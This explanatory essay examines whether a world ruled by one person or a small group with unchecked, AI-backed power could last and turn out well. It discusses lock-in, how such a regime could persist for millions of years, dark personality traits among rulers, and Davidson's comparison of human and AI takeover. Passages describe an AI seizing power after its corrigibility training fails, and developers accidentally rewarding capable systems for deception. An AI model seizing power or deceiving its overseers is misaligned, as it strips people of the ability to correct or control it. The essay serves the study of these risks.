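# Long-term outcomes when one person or a small group holds unbounded, unchecked power

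## What unbounded and unchecked power means, and what counts as a good outcome

Unchecked power is power whose holder nobody can remove, punish or overrule. Political thinkers have mostly treated it as something to prevent, based on the record of rulers who came close to having it. In the 2020s, a narrower question has drawn attention, mainly from philosophers and researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence. They ask whether the world would be good if one person or a handful of people held such power over everyone for a very long time, with technology able to carry out almost any wish. Answers differ widely, partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Absolute power" combines several properties that affect the arguments differently, and a "good" outcome can mean anything from an absence of torture to the best future humanity could reach.

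### Unbounded, unchecked and secure

Power is *unbounded* when only physics and the available resources limit it. A ruler with unbounded power can build a city without having to persuade, pay or frighten anyone. Power is *unchecked* when no one can remove, punish or overrule the person who has it, and it is *secure* when that person has no reason to fear losing it or coming to harm.

A ruler can have some of these without the others. A dictator whom nobody can depose may still depend on officials who carry out his orders slowly, badly or only on paper, so his power is unchecked but bounded. Two rivals with armies of machines might need no human help and still fear each other. A ruler whom no other person can threaten, but who has a failing heart, is unchecked but not secure.

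Pol Pot, who led the Khmer Rouge and ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, came about as close to absolute power as anyone in the twentieth century. In *Extreme power concentration*, a survey for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar cites his regime as a case of a few people with unchecked power over a population, and says it murdered a quarter of all Cambodians. Yet Pol Pot had none of the three properties in full. His economic plan demanded three tonnes of rice from every hectare, but harvests fell short. Local cadres, afraid for their lives, reported rice that did not exist, and people starved. He could also be removed. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978 and drove him out of Phnom Penh in about two weeks. Nor was he fully secure within his own movement. His regime tortured thousands of its own members into confessing to plots, and in 1978 it turned on the administration of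 an entire region, the Eastern Zone. In 1997, when he was back in the jungle, his own followers put him on trial.

Fear of betrayal drove a fair part of that killing, so security should have its own name. Hadshar observes that leaders certain of ruling forever would lose the rational motive for silencing or torturing dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. She also observes that they would have no incentive to keep serving other people once those people's interests became inconvenient. We cannot tell directly from past tyrannies which of these effects would matter more, because no tyrant has ever been this secure.

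### The singleton

The usual term for a world in which supreme power is held in one place is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain has to include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies or an alien civilisation close enough to interfere.

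This definition leaves open who makes the decisions. It could be a single person, a small elite, the voters of a democratic world republic, or a machine far more intelligent than any human. Bostrom even allows for a singleton with no ruler. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another might spread until people no longer gained by rejecting it, and if the code were detailed enough, it would coordinate the whole world's behaviour.

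A singleton can therefore exist without an unchecked ruler. Nobody outside a world republic, for example, could overrule it, but its citizens could dismiss every official in it. Only a dictatorship or rule by a small clique gives a singleton's powers to people whom no one can dismiss.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and he sees advantages in a good one. It could, for instance, end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space. It could also stop a state, elite group or individual from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else, although he notes that such a lead might itself produce a singleton.

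His main worry is that a bad singleton, with no independent states outside it, would escape the pressures that bad states face now. A state that ruins its economy loses ground to its competitors. Some of its people emigrate, foreign technology gradually comes in, other states may intervene, and a more successful neighboring society gives reformers something to copy.

### Why obedient AI makes the question a practical one

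For most of history, there was little reason to ask what a ruler who didn't need other people would do, because every ruler needed them. Rulers relied on soldiers to fight and clerks to keep records, and any of them could refuse, desert or do the job badly. The question matters now because AI may become able to do those jobs and obey its controllers. Discussions of it often assume superintelligent AI (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

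Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever directs that many people has to convince them that the undertaking is good, or at least tolerable, but a workforce of AI systems would need no convincing. The governed would lose leverage too, because strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed their labour, and uprisings would be less effective once machines did the fighting. Governments would also lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens, which is that healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less.

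Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that even democratic countries could well turn autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. The essay also argues that the company or state in control of superintelligence might become something like a world government without intending to. That company or state's AI systems could soon be doing more than 99% of the world's economic work, and its governing board would have had to decide whom those systems obey. It would then be up to the board whether to hand power back.

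Whether machines can refuse the worst orders, as some soldiers have, depends on the people who build and deploy them. Unlike a human soldier, a machine has something equivalent to a conscience only if somebody puts it there, and whoever controls the machine may be able to remove it. This is already in dispute. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude includes a right to refuse, with an analogy to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects that this document does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US military. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused and held to two limits, one of them a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

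Extreme concentration of power is not inevitable. AI might turn out less powerful than its developers expect, or capable systems might spread so widely that nobody keeps a lead. Hadshar considers extreme concentration far from guaranteed but likely enough to be very concerning.

### A scale for the value of futures

Judging how good a future under one ruler would be requires a way to compare futures. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) provides a scale. Extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, has the value 0, and futures worse than extinction have negative values. The best feasible future has the value 1. "Feasible" here refers to a future at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which is exceptionally good but still achievable. A future worth more than 0.5 is *mostly great*, and one worth more than 0.9 is *near-best*,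 or a *eutopia*.

Gambles define the values between 0 and 1. Suppose that, on some moral view, a guarantee of future F is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The lottery is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so F is also worth *p*. Gambles define values below zero in the same way. For example, a future has the value −1 if a coin toss between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as certain extinction.

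A gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, since eutopia is worth at least 0.9. Anyone who values a future at less than 0.5 must therefore prefer this gamble to a guarantee of that future, even if it would be a delightful place to live. That is hard to accept when the gamble carries a 40% chance that everyone dies. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the conclusion is not intuitively obvious, but they ultimately defend the view that leads to it, which is that many futures that seem wonderful are worth less than 0.5.

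Each value on this scale is relative to a moral view. The view must rank any two prospects, and its rankings must be consistent in the way that expected utility theory (the standard theory of choice under risk) requires. The numbers have no clear meaning for views that cannot meet these conditions. The scale does not presuppose that objective moral facts exist. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that a person who doubts such facts can read "the correct moral view" as the preferences they would have after ideal reflection, where reflection means examining and revising one's values through argument, information and experience.

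The thresholds are only convenient markers. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth the same as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, so even under a ruler who would waste most of what is possible, doubling a poor result could be an enormous gain.

### What "benign" can mean

Someone who predicts that an all-powerful ruler would be benign may have any of three standards in mind. The lowest is that the ruler is not cruel, and so does not torture, terrorise or massacre people. A higher standard is that life goes well for the people alive under the regime. The highest is that the future comes close to the best achievable, which means a value over 0.9 on the scale above.

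A ruler who withdrew to a palace and forgot about everyone else would not be cruel, but people might still go hungry. It can also be hard to say whether life goes well for a population. Hadshar considers a world in which most people are far better off materially than today's richest but have no say in any decision that shapes their lives. They flourish by a purely material measure, but on moral views that value justice and political standing for their own sake, they have lost something that comfort cannot replace.

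Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future that easily meets the two lower standards but may still fail the highest. In their "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. In one of their illustrations, this world has a value of 0.8 on moral views that put a ceiling on how much value there can be. On a view with no ceiling, its value is only 0.0001, because it occupies a single solar system when billions of galaxies are within reach. The figures are invented, but the gap between them reflects a real disagreement in ethics. MacAskill thinks the step from the present world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future.

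A future could also meet the highest standard and still fail the lower ones. A ruler could fill distant galaxies with blissful minds while mistreating the people of Earth. That future might score close to 1 on a view that simply adds up wellbeing.

Some apparent disputes about concentrated power arise because writers use different standards for a good outcome. One writer who expects a single ruler to bring peace and plenty may be picturing the same world as another who expects that ruler to lose nearly all achievable value.

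### What decides the outcome

Several processes affect which of these futures a ruler would bring about. The regime has to last, and institutions run by AI might last far longer than any dynasty. *Value lock-in* occurs when one set of values keeps directing the future and nobody can in practice change it. The ruler's character then matters a great deal, and it depends on what kind of person tends to gain such power and whether holding it makes that person worse or better. Reflection and good advice might correct the values the ruler started with. The ruler might also use technology to change those values directly. This could end in *wireheading*, which means producing pleasure or the signal of success without the things in the world that normally cause it.

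The ruler's values affect everyone else mainly through how resources are used. A mostly selfish ruler might leave a lot of resources for others, or very few. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that only a few uses of resources would make the future mostly great, even a generous ruler has to find them. The number of rulers may also matter, since a small group or a set of rival powers could do better or worse than one person.

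## How one regime could last for millions of years

The most oppressive governments of the twentieth century were short-lived. The Khmer Rouge lasted less than four years and the Nazis twelve. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, but the killing fell sharply after Stalin died in 1953. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than any of these, but still for less than a century.

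The economist Bryan Caplan discusses this record in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005) before the book was published, he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by chance. The danger limits itself if such regimes are short-lived by nature, but if chance ended them, a future ruler who studied his predecessors' mistakes might stay in power indefinitely.

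*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that technology could allow one regime to last for millions of years. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument does not require superintelligence.

### What has ended regimes so far

Every ruler so far has been mortal. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis when a dictator who has gathered all power to himself dies. Medicine might one day stop ageing, and a mind running on a computer would not age at all, but it is unclear how much longer this alone would keep a dictator in power. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have kept power for only four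 more years without ageing, presumably because most lose power some other way first.

Caplan puts more weight on succession. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he had, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Both regimes survived their leaders' deaths but changed course. Finding an heir who will not change course is hard, because a state that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn about those countries, and what they learn tends to demoralise them.

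AI might give a ruler a way round this. MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that copies of a person might fight each other, because humans want things for themselves and each copy would pursue its own happiness. An AI with no ambitions beyond the ruler's goals would be a safer successor.

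Betrayal by insiders was long a greater danger to dictators than popular revolt, but Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that protest is becoming a more common way for autocracies to end. Caplan doubts that the threat of revolution restrains dictators much, and in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007) he disputes the economist Ludwig von Mises's claim that the public would overthrow any dictator who defied it. Obedient machines would weaken both threats, because neither plotters nor protesters could win them over. MacAskill thinks there might be no discontent to suppress, because most of the population would probably be AI systems, which the ruler could have made to prefer his regime.

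The fall of a regime is also weaker evidence against lasting autocracy than it seems. Geddes, Wright and Frantz collected data on 280 autocratic regimes in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* and pointed out that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

Conquest ended the Nazi regime, and it ended the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading it. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan believes that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no neighbours. Caplan therefore fears both technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards world government. In a later Econlib post (2008), he warns that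 exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become the excuse for unifying the world. A regime might last without ruling everyone, though. If defending territory became far easier than attacking it, a ruler could keep his share indefinitely while others kept theirs.

Official doctrines have drifted as technology changed society. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to weaken earlier, because a faction with an overwhelming lead could cope with almost any surprise.

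Droughts and epidemics have toppled governments too. Machines do not eat or catch human diseases, and a regime that ran on them could keep spare copies of its software and rebuilding equipment all over the planet.

### Storing and copying a ruler's wishes

Even in a regime that nothing could topple, people might gradually forget its original purpose. Writing preserves some of a founder's wishes, but not enough to prevent this. People today can read the Bible, but they have no way to find out what its writers would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology.

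Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the ruler's values as a mind instead of a text. It could be an emulation of the ruler's own brain, if that becomes possible. Otherwise it could be an AI that had questioned the ruler at length about how his wishes apply to strange cases, and had a huge amount of data about him with which to predict his answers to new ones. Either way, the specification of his values would be a digital file that could answer questions.

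Files decay, but copies can protect them. If a file has only one copy, with a 0.1% chance of corruption per century, its chance of surviving a million years (10,000 centuries) is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

Now suppose the regime keeps three copies, compares them every century and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. It loses the original only if at least two copies go bad in the same century. If *p* is the 0.1% chance that a given copy goes bad in a century, the probability of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 3 in a million. Over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the risk is about 3%. With five copies, three have to go bad in the same century, and the risk over a million years drops to about 0.01%. With nine copies, the risk over a *trillion* years is roughly 0.1%.

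Modern error-correcting codes are far more efficient than plain copying. Similar methods protect computation by having several machines carry out each step and using the most common answer in the next. A task of *w* operations then requires total work proportional to *w* log *w*, which is feasible even for enormous tasks.

The weak assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of them came from causes that struck every copy at once. Such an event would have a 0.01% chance in any century. The chance of at least one in a million years would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, regardless of the number of copies.

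Some of these common causes are physical. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so a careful regime would spread its copies out so that only a worldwide disaster could destroy them all. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, has estimated the chance that natural disasters will end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000, the same rate as in the example. Finnveden and colleagues expect machines to be hardier than humans. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants, and a civilisation that ran on nuclear power could keep running until the air cleared.

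Failures that start inside the system and affect every copy at once are more worrying. A bug in the software that compares and repairs the copies could corrupt them all. If the copies are minds, a single argument might change all their goals in the same way. None of them would be malfunctioning, and a majority vote among them would confirm the change. Error correction can't rule this out, because it can guarantee only that a program runs correctly, and its goals can change even when it does.

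### Interpreting the wishes and enforcing them

An AI that governs has to keep learning, and learning may alter its goals. Human values seem to be closely tied to habits, intuitions and beliefs, and if AI values are similar, new experience could shift them. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping the original mind switched off. When a hard case comes up, the regime starts a fresh copy, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

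The fresh copy still has to learn about a world that may have changed radically, so the regime needs a way to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts. It could start many copies and give each the evidence in a different order. If their rulings depended on the order, something other than the facts would be influencing them. It could also have less-informed copies question better-informed ones and report any conclusion that the ruler would never have accepted.

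Sometimes the copies would fail to agree. A regime that feared drift enough could then settle for a mediocre but safe option, and train simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the others. It could go further and forbid philosophy, in which case values that would not withstand examination might last forever.

The regime would give everyday work to AI systems that it tested thoroughly and reset often. Frequent resets are harder to use in research, since a researcher has to think about a problem for a long time, so copies that had spent much less time on the problem would have to approve each new idea. Supervisors might also be able to read the other systems' internal computations and notice a change of goals without seeing the argument that caused it. This would partly address the worry that a single argument could convert every copy. If the AI systems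 have morally important interests, testing and resetting them could be a serious wrong, whatever the ruler's values.

The regime must also keep rivals from arising. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Its loyal AI systems could then vastly outnumber everyone else, and it could assign one to watch each human being. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, could be rented for about $10 an hour, and they expect the price to keep falling. They also doubt that a regime would need to watch people so closely to stay in power permanently. It would mainly have to stop others from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. It might not even need to censor criticism from people who could not threaten it.

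### How long it could last, and on what conditions

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built along these lines could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to back it at the start and give it the means to defend itself. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

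Someone would also need to have solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The authors think solving an easier version would be enough. The AI would only need to be about as capable as a human, and because a dominant regime could ban all competing systems, its engineers could use slow and expensive methods. If nobody solves the problem, the authors expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge, in which case no human ruler's values would be locked in.

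The authors are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could get that far by preventing change of every kind. To last beyond one or two billion years, it would have to leave Earth, where complex life will probably have died out by then as the Sun evolves. Freezing technology early would help protect the regime's values but might leave it stuck on Earth, and continuing to learn in order to leave would increase the risk of drift. The regime might also meet stronger aliens, and unexpected discoveries in physics could upset plans for the next trillion years. Leaving aliens aside, the authors think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

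A common objection is that history has always been in flux, so the effects of anything people do now will fade over time. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. In other words, past flux is weak evidence of future flux if its causes, such as death and foreign competition, are about to disappear. This reply seems right, but it only removes one argument against very long rule.

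A more serious objection is how reliable the regime would have to be. To have a 99% chance of surviving for a million years at a constant level of risk, it would need to keep the combined chance of failure from all causes below about one in a million per century. That total includes causes nobody has thought of yet, and no human institution has lasted long enough to provide evidence about risks that small. Finnveden and colleagues concede that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

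But a regime's risk of losing power may not be constant. MacAskill describes what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can hold power for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. A regime with a 95% chance of surviving each period would survive all of them about 42% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would do so about 84% of the time. However, the last period is more than 650,000 years long, so a 5% risk over that period averages less than 1 in 100,000 per century. This calculation depends on the risk continuing to fall as the regime ages, which is the point in dispute.

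Another doubt is whether *any* set of values could last in this way. If careful reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, regimes that think hard about ethics will end up alike, whatever values they started with. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would then hold only for regimes that refused to pursue some questions.

Published estimates of the likelihood are low but not negligible. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism in roughly the next century below 1%, partly because it gives a ruler who tries to entrench himself only a 5% chance of success, since the rest of the world would resist. Both estimates are rough guesses about totalitarian rule in particular, and a milder unchecked ruler might meet less resistance.

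### Locking in a position, a set of values or a procedure

People use "lock-in" for several situations with different consequences. A ruler can lock in his *position*, so that nobody can remove him, but remain free to change his mind about everything else. He can lock in his *present values*, so that they stay in force after he dies or stops believing in them. He can also lock in a *procedure* for changing values, such as a vote, and leave the results open.

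When only the ruler's position is fixed, the future depends on what he comes to want. He might reflect for a thousand years and improve, or he might hand power back. MacAskill therefore thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether any person or regime does. MacAskill still regards a global dictatorship as a turning point, because a dictator may well want to entrench himself and would never have to listen to anyone who disagrees.

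If a ruler builds machines to enforce his present values permanently, he could not change the regime by changing his mind later, because the machines would treat his new values as a fault and keep enforcing the old ones. They would also continue after his death, so the regime could be permanent even if no ruler ever lived past eighty.

Fixing a procedure can keep change possible as well as prevent it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every influence except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Much the same machinery could lock in a doctrine, so the details of the procedure are crucial. If every amendment needed the approval of priests whom the ruler had designed, the doctrine would in practice be fixed.

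Definitions of lock-in that depend on whether change is possible can miss some of this. Ord speaks of features of civilisation that are almost impossible to change. MacAskill objects that this leaves out powerful people who could change course but never will. Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in by predictability, so that something is locked in once the range of ways it could realistically turn out has narrowed greatly. By that test, an immortal ruler who could change his mind but certainly won't has locked in his values as surely as one who has given orders to his machines.

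### Whether a ruler would choose to be bound

Optimists about concentrated power doubt that a secure ruler would permanently fix his values, because he would give up freedom by doing so. If he already controls everything, he has no obvious reason to order his machines to disobey him later. People do not usually arrange their lives so that they can never change their minds, and a ruler who kept his options open could still correct a mistake centuries after making it. Finnveden and colleagues allow that perhaps almost no human would build a permanent institution around a goal that he could not later change.

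This is a good argument about a ruler's values, but it does not apply to his hold on power, because someone who values his freedom to decide will want to keep the power that gives him that freedom. It also has little bearing on what happens after him. A ruler can bind his successors without giving up any of his own freedom, and if he distrusts them, he has a strong reason to do so.

Some rulers would also want to keep their own values from changing. A man who expects to live for ten thousand years has reason to distrust the person he will become, especially if he has watched old comrades lose their conviction. A devout ruler may see no value in being free to lose his faith, and might even use technology to make his certainty unshakeable. People with more ordinary convictions could also want to lock in their values. MacAskill remarks that *not* doing so can seem reckless to democrats and fascists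 alike, since each would risk a future governed by the other's values.

The argument from freedom applies to a ruler who already feels safe, but he might make the important decisions earlier, while he was still afraid. Dirsus reports in *How Tyrants Fall* that two-thirds of dictators whose regimes are built around them personally end up in prison, in exile or dead when they lose power. AGI could also pack many years' worth of upheaval into one, so a ruler might have to make society far more stable than it is now just to live out a normal lifespan in safety. Once he had done that, making the arrangement permanent might take little extra effort.

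A ruler also cannot undo a decision to bind himself permanently, so he stays free only if he never makes one. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance in any given century that he does, out of fear or religious enthusiasm. Over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, his chance of remaining free is about 1 in 22,000. He might become less likely to bind himself as the centuries pass. But to be sure of staying free, he would have to set up institutions that could stop anyone, including himself, from making the decision permanent, and that would mean locking in a procedure.

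## What kind of person would come to hold such power

Whether a secure ruler would keep an open mind, bind his successors or give power back depends on his character. Absolute power normally goes to someone who wanted it, beat his rivals for it and was willing to take it over their objections. Traits that help a person do this will be more common among those who succeed than among everyone else.

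The strength of this selection depends on how someone gains power. The leader of a coup is subject to all of it, while an heir may be subject to none. In Forethought's example of a company that unintentionally becomes something like a world government, the board members would have competed for their jobs but never decided to overpower anyone.

### Dark traits

Psychologists use the term *dark triad* for three overlapping traits. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends, with little regard for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Adding sadism, or pleasure in other people's suffering, makes the *dark tetrad*. People have all four traits to varying degrees, and those who score high on one tend to score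 high on the others, so some psychologists propose a single "dark factor" behind them all.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that people with very high levels of malevolent traits often rise to power and do exceptional harm once they have it. Its main evidence is the record of twentieth-century dictators. Stalin, for example, repeatedly turned on old comrades and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. The paper also suggests that such people would do well in the conditions that produce dictatorships because, where there is no rule of law, anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a considerable disadvantage.

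Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the historical evidence could mislead, because historians may notice signs of cruelty in leaders who caused catastrophes and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Ideology and political instability matter too, although Stalin's successors broadly shared his ideology and did much less harm. Althaus and Baumann also name five people who rose to the top of fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well: Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Juan Carlos I of Spain, Lee Kuan Yew and Gorbachev. Two of them did not have to fight for power, which may be relevant. The emperor Antoninus Pius adopted Marcus Aurelius as his heir, and Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor.

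Psychopathy can make people impulsive, and reckless people are more likely to end up in prison than in office. But callous people are not always impulsive, and Althaus and Baumann think those with good self-control are probably more dangerous. Researchers know least about this group because they have mostly studied prisoners, and callous people with good self-control are seldom convicted of anything and have no reason to see a therapist. Those who deal with such a person directly can also misjudge him, as Churchill did when he said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

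Sincere belief in a good cause is not much reassurance either. *What is malevolence?*, a later survey of the research by Althaus and his co-authors, points out that people with dark traits can also have real moral convictions. Stalin, for example, repeatedly risked prison and death for communism.

### How common the traits are among leaders

Estimates of how many people are psychopaths depend heavily on the test. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults who were neither prisoners nor patients. It found an overall rate of 4.5%, but only 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised or a version of it. That checklist is the standard clinical test, and it gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, so it may miss callous people who stay out of trouble with the law.

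The same analysis gives a rate of 12.9% for people in certain companies and professional organisations. Althaus and his co-authors find this unsurprising, since some of these people were managers with power over subordinates. However, the figure comes from only three studies with 668 people in total. One covered only managers and executives, another purchasing and supply professionals, and the third the staff of an advertising agency, nearly half of whom were low-level employees.

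The evidence on whether psychopathic people become leaders is better. Landay, Harms and Credé re-analysed 92 datasets in a 2019 study and found only weak correlations, Medical News Today reported. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but there was almost no such link among women. In the study's abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, they conclude that concern about psychopathic leaders in organisations "may be overblown". But in an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Landay and Harms wrote that although the average chief executive was unlikely to be a psychopath, organisations were completely failing to screen out men with such tendencies.

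The evidence for narcissism is clearer. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another analysis of many earlier studies, reports that narcissists are more likely than other people to become leaders but no more likely to be effective. Their extraversion can explain why they get chosen.

Politicians may differ from the general public more than managers do. Althaus and his co-authors cite a survey in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on six questions about the dark factor, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is a large difference, especially since candidates have good reason to hide such traits. But politicians and students also differ in many other ways.

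*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) comes closest to studying this kind of ruler. It uses ratings by more than 1,800 scholars to compare 157 leaders who competed in elections around the world between 2016 and 2019. Fourteen of them had autocratic tendencies, including Putin, Erdoğan and Duterte. These autocrats scored higher on all three dark-triad traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism), even compared with other right-wing leaders. But the scholars already knew how the leaders had behaved in public, so the ratings may partly describe the same conduct that led to them being classed as autocrats.

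Even a weak correlation between a dark trait and the ability to gain power can matter when selection is extreme. Suppose both follow bell curves with a correlation of only 0.1, and the ruler comes from the top one in ten million for ability to gain power. About 7% of people at that level would be more than two standard deviations above average on the dark trait, compared with 2.3% of the whole population. If the correlation were 0.3, the share would be about 34%. These figures assume that the relationship is the same at the extremes as in the middle, which no study of managers can establish. The correlation may also be higher where rivals settle disputes by killing each other. The research gives good reason to expect an absolute ruler to be worse than average, but not to expect a sadist.

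The average person is not a very comforting standard, though. Althaus and his co-authors examined responses to a dark-factor questionnaire from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing had no consequences, and some of those people may have been joking or thinking of one particular enemy. But an absolute ruler could act on such a wish, even if it concerned only one enemy.

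### Whether AI would change the selection

MacAskill has argued that the process of becoming a global dictator selects for Machiavellianism, sadism and other dark traits. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that this was true historically but might be less true of someone who took over with AI. Such a person might need less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate others, and more technical understanding and appreciation of what is at stake. He is therefore unsure whether an AI-enabled dictator would have worse values than the average person, whose values he rates fairly low. He agrees that the dictator's values would probably be worse than ideal, but thinks that is the wrong comparison.

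Someone with an obedient army of machines would not have to charm generals or outwit party bosses, so skill at manipulation would matter less in seizing power. But the need for followers has also kept some people out of power, because potential followers can refuse to help someone who frightens them, and an army of machines would remove that check. Technical foresight may put a person in a position to take over, but they must still choose to do it, and someone with a strong respect for other people's rights would probably decide against it.

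### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) leans towards the view that a human using AI to seize power would be worse than an AI system seizing power for itself, though many people assume the opposite. The essay, which Davidson calls a rough research note, directly addresses what a seizure of power would tell us about the values of whoever carried it out.

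Davidson first compares the average human with AI. He argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, partly because evolution rewarded selfishness and everyday life often still does. He thinks the AI models of the time were nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He attributes this to developers rewarding models in training for being helpful, honest and harmless, and monitoring them much more closely than any society can monitor its members. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would, but worries that developers might accidentally reward very capable systems for deceiving them.

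But the relevant comparison is between the humans and AIs that would actually seize power, rather than between a random human and a random AI, and among these AI could lose its advantage. We know roughly what people want and how much they differ, but far less about what future AI systems will want. Davidson illustrates the effect with a graph of two bell curves, a narrow one for humans and a wide one for AI, and a line that marks how bad someone's values must be before they would seize power.

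The graph has no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the goodness of human values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have a mean of 1, which makes them better on average, but a standard deviation of 3. If everyone who scores below −1 seizes power and nobody else does, then 16% of humans and 25% of AIs seize power.

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score of those below a cut-off *c* is μ − σ × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − μ)/σ, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of that curve below *z*. For humans, *z* is −1 and the average is 0 − 0.242/0.159, or about −1.5. For AIs, *z* is −0.67 and the average is 1 − 3 × 0.319/0.252, or about −2.8. So AIs that seize power have much worse values on average than humans who do, even though AIs as a whole have better values on average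 than humans.

Davidson then rejects the assumption behind this result. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their final goals. A person with excellent goals might decide that taking charge is the best way to achieve them, while a thoroughly selfish person might never consider a coup. The equivalent trait in AI is *corrigibility*, a willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. If an AI took over, its training in corrigibility must have failed, but its developers might still have succeeded in giving it fairly good values.

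Suppose the same fractions of humans and AIs seize power as before, but they are now the ones with the least respect for rules, and respect for rules correlates with good values at only 0.3. Selection then lowers the averages only 30% as much. The average human who seizes power scores about −0.5 and the average AI about −0.1, so the AI is now slightly better. The two would be equal at a correlation of about 0.44.

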